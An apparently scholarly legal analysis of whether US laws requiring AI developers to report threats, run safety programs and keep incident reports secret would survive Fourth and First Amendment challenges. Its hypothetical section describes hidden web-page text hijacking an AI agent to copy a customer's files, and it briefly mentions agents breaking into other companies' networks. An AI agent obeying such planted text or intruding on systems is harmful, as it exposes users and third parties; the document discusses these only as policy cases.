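| Report threats that the developer should have noticed | Uncertain, because the developer has to search to avoid a penalty |
| Monitor all conversations and report threats | The developer becomes a government agent, and the search needs a warrant or an exception |

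The BSA requires banks both to monitor customers and to report anything they have "reason to suspect". Congress could not safely copy that combination for chatbots, because its constitutionality depends on customers having no protected interest in the records.

#### What officials may read

Even if the developer's search is private, officials may not be free to read everything it sends them. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), officials may generally repeat a private search but not go beyond it.

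In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. The national center opened the email and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, concluded that the center was part of the government or acting for it, and that it had searched further than AOL had. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported four files that matched known images, but no employee had opened them. The Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to look at them. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result a year earlier, reasoning that a match made it virtually certain what a file would show.

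Conversations about weapons would be harder for the government than these images. Software has no list of known conversations to match them against, so it can only estimate whether one is dangerous. Nobody could be virtually certain what a conversation said until a person had read it. A careful law would therefore require the developer's staff to read a conversation before reporting it, and to send only the part they had read.

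A user could also argue from *Carpenter* that a duty to report might itself cause a search, no matter who found the conversation first. In that case, the phone company already held the location records, but the government still carried out a search when it made the company hand them over. The cases about abuse images only partly answer this argument. Those images are illegal to possess, so their owners have little legitimate privacy to lose, but asking a chatbot about bacteria is usually legal.

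#### Exceptions for public safety

If the law did cause a government search, it could still be valid under the "special needs" exception, which allows some searches without a warrant when they serve a purpose other than ordinary law enforcement. The Court upheld the railroad tests because they were meant to prevent accidents. The government could argue that preventing a biological attack is at least as important.

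*Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) shows the limit of this exception. A public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police. The Supreme Court held that testing them without consent was unconstitutional because the immediate purpose was to gather evidence for the police, even if the hospital ultimately hoped to get the women into treatment. A duty to report straight to the FBI would be open to the same objection. The government would do better to have developers report first to a body that assesses biological threats, and to limit the use of the reports in prosecutions for other crimes.

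A separate exception lets officials act without a warrant in an emergency. It would probably cover a user who said an attack was planned for tomorrow, but not every suspicious conversation.

#### The developer's own objection

A developer could also object that a duty to report compels it to speak. It would have to judge what someone else's words meant and give the government its opinion, which is close to the role of "censors for the State" that the Ninth Circuit rejected in *NetChoice*. The commercial speech cases would offer the government little help. *Sanchez* treated reports about the conduct of other firms as too far removed from a company's own business, and a user's suspected plot is even further removed.

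The government would answer that doctors and teachers have long had to report suspected child abuse, which also requires judgment. The California law in *NetChoice* covered a vague range of harm to children, including harm from lawful material. A duty limited to apparent plans to build a biological weapon would serve a clearer interest and require developers to give far fewer opinions about lawful speech. It might survive even strict scrutiny if the law defined those plans narrowly.

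#### The facts that would decide the case

The government's best argument is that the Constitution does not entitle a private company to keep quiet about evidence it has already found of a possible mass killing. That argument is sound, but it applies only to a law that requires developers to report what they have found for themselves. If a law requires them to search, the user's best argument is that the government may not get around the warrant requirement by making a company read everyone's private conversations, and that argument is also sound.

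A court would look closely at whether the developer monitored conversations before the law existed. If it already did so to enforce its own rules, the search would look private, but if it began only after Congress threatened penalties, the user could cite *Skinner* to argue that the search should be attributed to the government. The court would also need to know what the company had told users about monitoring, whether an employee had read the conversation, how specific the apparent plan was and how much of the user's history the company had sent.

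Those facts would probably first come out in a criminal trial, because a user rarely learns of a report before an arrest and a developer that sued earlier might be limited to asserting its own rights, as the banks were in *Shultz*. Even if the court found a Fourth Amendment violation, it might still admit the conversation as evidence. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use evidence from an unconstitutional search because the officer had reasonably relied on a statute that a court later struck down.

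## Would program duties and secrecy rules on frontier AI developers stand?

A duty to run a safety program would probably stand where it governs what a developer does, such as testing its models and hiring an auditor. It would be more vulnerable where it requires the developer to publish views on disputed risks or change a model's output. A secrecy rule copied from the one for suspicious activity reports would be much harder to defend. An AI incident report is mostly about the developer's own product, so a ban on mentioning the report could easily extend to the incident itself.

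### Bank programs and AI safety programs

Most parts of a bank's compliance program have a counterpart in the AI laws and bills, or could easily have one.

| Part of a bank's program | Counterpart for an AI developer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies and controls | Safety framework | The developer has to publish it |
| Compliance officer | An executive responsible for the framework | Little |
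| Staff training | Teaching staff to recognize and report dangerous model behavior | Little |
| Customer due diligence | Testing a model for dangerous abilities | A bank studies its customers, a developer its own product |
| Independent testing | Outside audit | A bank may use its own employee, while Illinois requires an independent auditor |

"Testing" means different things for banks and AI developers. A bank's independent test checks whether its compliance program works, so the AI equivalent is the audit. Developers test a model to look for the danger itself, much as a bank looks for suspicious patterns in an account.

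Almost all the duties in the table regulate conduct. A court would probably uphold these duties under rational-basis review, or under the *O'Brien* test where a duty incidentally involves some writing. But the comparison with banks is weaker in three respects.

#### Charters and deposit insurance

AI developers have no federal charter or insured deposits, but neither do casinos and jewelers, which still have to run compliance programs.

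The lack of examiners is a bigger problem, because a developer that is unsure what a rule requires often has nobody to ask. California reduces this problem by penalizing a developer for breaking its own framework, which it should understand. The FRONTIER Act's standard for the largest developers, whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, is much less definite. A vagueness challenge to that standard would be stronger if the government fined a developer before an assessor had told it what to fix.

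For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a bank charter may be a government contract. A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that federal agencies use to be neutral and nonpartisan. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs from nearly all regulation, but concedes that this order might be constitutional because it covers only the government's own models. Agencies could more easily defend a requirement that their AI suppliers run safety programs, since it would not regulate the viewpoints in the models' outputs. But the requirement would not apply to a developer that declined to sell to the government.

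#### Crimes and predictions

A bank's program helps enforce laws against existing crimes, such as structuring and money laundering, whereas a safety framework often deals with disasters that have never happened.

Governments can regulate a technology before it causes a disaster. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) suggest modeling AI rules on the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. A drug company has to test a new drug before selling it, and a reactor needs features to prevent accidents even if it has never had one. These examples support a duty to take precautions more than a duty to publish forecasts, because the regulator mainly wants the product to be safe.

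It is also harder to show that a rule fits its purpose when the harm is only predicted. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe the way investigators can compare a customer's deposits with the law on structuring. Program duties would therefore be easier to defend if lawmakers tied them to behavior that developers have already seen, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems. A rule requiring a developer to isolate its test network is obviously connected to that problem.

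#### Views on disputed risks

Suppose a developer believes that AI escaping human control is science fiction. A law could require the developer to publish the tests it runs and the results that would make it withhold a model. The developer could truthfully answer that it runs no tests for loss of control. If the law instead required the developer to explain how it will reduce that risk, the developer would have to accept that the risk deserves attention.

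SB 53 is closer to the second version, because it names the catastrophic risks and requires large developers to explain how they assess and reduce them. A challenger could rely on *X Corp.*, where the Ninth Circuit objected to making platforms describe their policies in the state's terms. It could also cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), where the Supreme Court struck down California's disclosure requirements for crisis pregnancy centers. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the Court refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test because abortion was a controversial topic, and companies now use the decision against disclosures on very different subjects.

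California can reasonably answer that it lets each developer write its own framework, and that a description of a company's safety procedures is a fact about the company even if the risk is disputed. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have applied *Zauderer* to a securities rule that required companies to explain why they were buying back their shares. A developer's reasons for its safety thresholds are not very different. The state's position would be weaker if officials rejected a framework because it gave too little weight to the risk of losing control.

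A legislature could lower the risk by requiring the tests and the audit in one provision and the public explanation in another, and by stating that either should survive if a court strikes down the other. A developer that won a compelled-speech challenge would then still have to do the tests and the audit.

### Is making a model conduct or expression?

The case for treating program duties as rules about conduct rests on the premise that a developer is making a product. Some scholars and advocates think the developer is also speaking. Their argument resembles the one made about software authors, but a language model produces new text that its developer has never seen, which raises the question of whose speech it is.

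#### Salib's argument

The best-known argument against protection comes from Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. It proceeds by elimination:

1. The First Amendment fully protects a communication only if it comes from someone with First Amendment rights.
2. A model's answer is not the developer's communication. Engineers do not write the rules that produce it, and they want a system that can discuss almost anything. A chatbot can describe the mating habits of the corn rootworm although nobody at the company knows or cares about them.
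3. It is not the user's communication either, because people ask a chatbot questions to get something they had not already thought of.
4. The model has no constitutional rights of its own. Foreign citizens abroad have none under the First Amendment, and neither do animals.
5. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. If none of them is speaking, the company is not speaking.

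Developers do shape their models, for example by rating answers so that the model learns to give better ones. Salib compares this to raising a child. A mother who teaches her daughter to be kind is not herself speaking when the girl says she loves an aunt the mother dislikes.

Other writers reach a similar result for different reasons. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that models lack the intent that speech requires. Moses thinks in *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'* (2026) that it is enough that the output is not human when the model generates it, but leaves room for protection once the output is connected to a user or recipient.

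Salib accepts that users have an interest in reading what a model writes, but argues that it gets only weak protection. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused entry to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics wanted to hear. The Supreme Court upheld the decision because the government had a legitimate reason. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, has objected that the case was about immigration. Salib replies with *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), where the Court was similarly lenient toward a limit on journalists' interviews with prisoners.

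#### The reply

Barthold's best argument is also based on the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office would deliver a Chinese communist magazine only if the addressee sent back a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened the addressee's rights. A publisher in China had no more First Amendment rights than a professor in Belgium, so *Lamont* is hard to reconcile with the claim that readers get little protection when the speaker has none. *Lamont* also makes Sunstein's explanation of *Mandel* more convincing, since nobody in *Lamont* was trying to enter the country.

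Barthold's second argument is that developers are editors. They choose the training data, decide what the model should aim for and set limits on its answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court described a social network's selection of posts as protected editorial activity, though Barthold admits the passage was not strictly necessary to the ruling. When Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis in 2024, the public blamed Google, evidently because people saw the pictures as the result of the company's choices, and Google then changed the system.

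This second argument, that developers act as editors, is less convincing for most answers. Barthold compares a developer to the organizers of a parade, whom the Court protected in *Hurley* (1995) even though they let in almost every group and did not edit the groups' messages. But the organizers knew who was marching, while a developer normally hasn't seen an answer before the user does. The argument is strongest for deliberate choices about a model's values or political tone, and an unexpected answer about rootworms is where it is weakest.

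No appeals court appears to have settled whether AI output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after the death of her 14-year-old son. Judge Anne Conway declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it (Branum, *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, 2026). The case settled in January 2026. Conway's approach is a sensible compromise because it protects readers without deciding that a machine can speak.

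Branum also raises a practical objection to denying protection altogether. If the Constitution protected only human writing, platforms and officials would need to know who wrote each post. Software cannot reliably identify the author, and identity checks would make it harder to speak anonymously. This problem is serious for rules about posts from unknown authors but much smaller for safety programs, because the government already knows which company made the model.

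#### What each answer means for scrutiny

Salib's argument covers what a model produces, and he expressly leaves open whether training it is expressive. He suggests that rating an answer might convey the rater's opinion, or it might be more like a factory worker rejecting a faulty brake part. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because the weights instruct only a machine.

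| Rule | If outputs are not protected speech | If outputs or editorial choices are protected |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the model and name a responsible officer | Rational basis | Rational basis |
| Test for dangerous abilities and keep the results | Rational basis | Probably rational basis, and intermediate at most |
| Withhold a model until it stops giving weapon instructions | A legitimate reason may be enough, or intermediate | Probably strict, though a narrow rule might survive |
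| Make a model express or avoid particular views | Uncertain | Strict, and the rule would almost certainly fail |
| Publish the developer's own opinion of a disputed risk | Possibly strict | Possibly strict |

The last row is the same in both columns because people at the company write the safety framework, or at least adopt it as the company's own statement. Even if a court accepted Salib's whole argument, the government would still have to defend making the developer publish its views.

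The first two rows hardly change either. Barthold accepts that states can regulate a developer's data practices and cybersecurity, but objects when they regulate the content of a model's outputs. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, also considers many outputs protected, but thinks the important considerations are a rule's purpose and its effect on speech. A court could therefore uphold most of a safety program without deciding whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

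#### Testing a model and changing its answers

A law might require a developer to ask its model 500 times for help writing malicious software and record how often it complies. The developer's own staff would ask the questions, and the law would not change the answers the public receives. This testing resembles a crash test, and the government would need only a modest justification for requiring it.

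A second law might require the model to refuse all such requests. Users, including security researchers with good reasons to ask, would then lose access to some text. If courts treated the outputs as protected speech, they would probably apply strict scrutiny, because officials would have to read an answer to know whether the law allowed it. Salib thinks a ban limited to the most dangerous outputs, such as instructions for the nerve agent VX, might survive. But users can often get around a model's limits, so he wants regulators to penalize less dangerous answers too, such as instructions for tear gas or rat poison. That safety margin would be hard to defend under strict scrutiny.

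Many laws would fall between these two. A law that bars the release of a model that complies more than five times in 500 requires the developer to change the model's answers as well as test them. Mark and Scher would treat a requirement for official approval before release as an administrative prior restraint, which they expect courts to allow if the procedure has enough safeguards. The subject of the test also matters. A pass mark for malicious software serves an interest in preventing crime, but one for "balanced" answers about elections would let officials decide what balance means. Courts should be far more suspicious of the election test, even if the law calls both safety testing.

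### Three kinds of secrecy

Discussions of confidential incident reporting often run together three rules that have very different effects on the developer.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it restrict the developer's speech? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency keeps the report out of public records | Officials | No |
| The developer may not reveal the report | Developer and its staff | Yes, about what it told the government |
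| The developer may not reveal the incident | Developer and its staff | Yes, about events in its own business |

California has adopted only the first rule, so developers remain free to publish their own reports. They have no First Amendment complaint about the exemption, though journalists may object to it. The exemption may also encourage developers to report more candidly.

The second rule would copy the ban on revealing SARs. Under that ban, a bank can still discuss a customer's deposits, because many deposits look odd and an outsider cannot be sure which ones the bank reported. But if the law lists the AI incidents that a developer must report, such as an agent breaking into another company's network, anyone who knows about the break-in also knows that the developer had to report it. Because the SAR rule bans disclosing anything that would reveal a report, a copy of it might require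 the developer to stay silent about the break-in too.

SARs are kept secret mainly to avoid alerting a suspect, a reason that is also missing from most AI incidents. When a model misbehaves by itself, the report concerns the developer, which already knows about it. Secrecy makes more sense when the developer has reported a user who seems to be planning an attack, and a disclosure ban limited to those reports would be much easier to justify.

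The third rule is the most vulnerable because it would forbid a company to describe facts it discovered itself. The reporter who won the grand jury case had also discovered his own facts, whereas a company that receives an FBI letter learns the secret from the letter. Salib's theory would not help the government here. He distinguishes between stopping a model from producing a dangerous formula and stopping a company from posting a formula it already has, and he accepts that the company might be speaking when it posts one.

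### A security flaw that still needs fixing

The government's case for a secrecy rule is strongest when the secret is a flaw that attackers could use. Suppose a developer discovers that hidden text on a web page can take control of its AI agent, and that an attacker has already used this method to copy a customer's files. The developer has to report the attack within 72 hours but expects to need three weeks to fix the flaw.

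An exemption from public records law would work well. The agency would learn about the flaw without having to release the details, and the developer could warn its customers to disconnect the agent.

A ban on revealing the report would add little security, because an attacker gains nothing useful from knowing that the developer filed a form. It could do harm if the developer's lawyers concluded that warning customers would reveal the report. A ban on revealing the incident itself would certainly stop the warning, so customers would keep using an unsafe agent for three weeks while the original attacker still knew how to control it.

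A ban on publishing the hidden text itself has a stronger justification, because anyone who read it could copy the attack. Mark and Scher explain that to defend a direct ban on publication, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Working instructions for taking over thousands of agents might meet that standard, at least until the fix is ready. The government would still have to explain why it needed a ban, since the developer has its own reasons not to publish the instructions. The ban would matter mainly for a careless company or an angry former employee. Most of the justification would disappear after the three weeks, whereas the SAR rule never expires.

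#### Conflict with publication duties

A ban could also make it impossible to obey other laws. If the developer planned to release a new model with the same flaw the following week, California would require it to publish a report summarizing the model's risks. The developer could not describe the flaw without breaking the ban, but omitting it could mislead customers about a known danger.

Securities law could create a second conflict. If the developer is a public company and decides on Tuesday that the attack matters to investors, it has to disclose the attack by the following Monday, two weeks before the fix is due. Under a total ban on disclosure, it could not obey both laws.

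Redaction, which SB 53 already allows, solves most of this problem. The developer could say that it had found a serious flaw, tell customers how to protect themselves, and withhold the hidden text. This works only if the secrecy rule covers the technical details but lets the developer disclose that the flaw and the report exist.

#### Conflict with whistleblower protection

Suppose an engineer believes that the developer could finish the fix in three days but has given it low priority. California's whistleblower rule would normally protect a warning to the state attorney general, but a federal ban that allowed disclosure only to the agency receiving the report would make that warning illegal. Where the two laws conflicted, the federal one would prevail, and the engineer would lose the state's protection.

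Congress could avoid that result by exempting warnings to any authority that can investigate the danger. The exemption would not protect an engineer who went to a newspaper after officials did nothing. But if the engineer disclosed the delay but not the hidden text, the government would have trouble justifying punishment, because the disclosure would expose the company's conduct without showing anyone how to repeat the attack.
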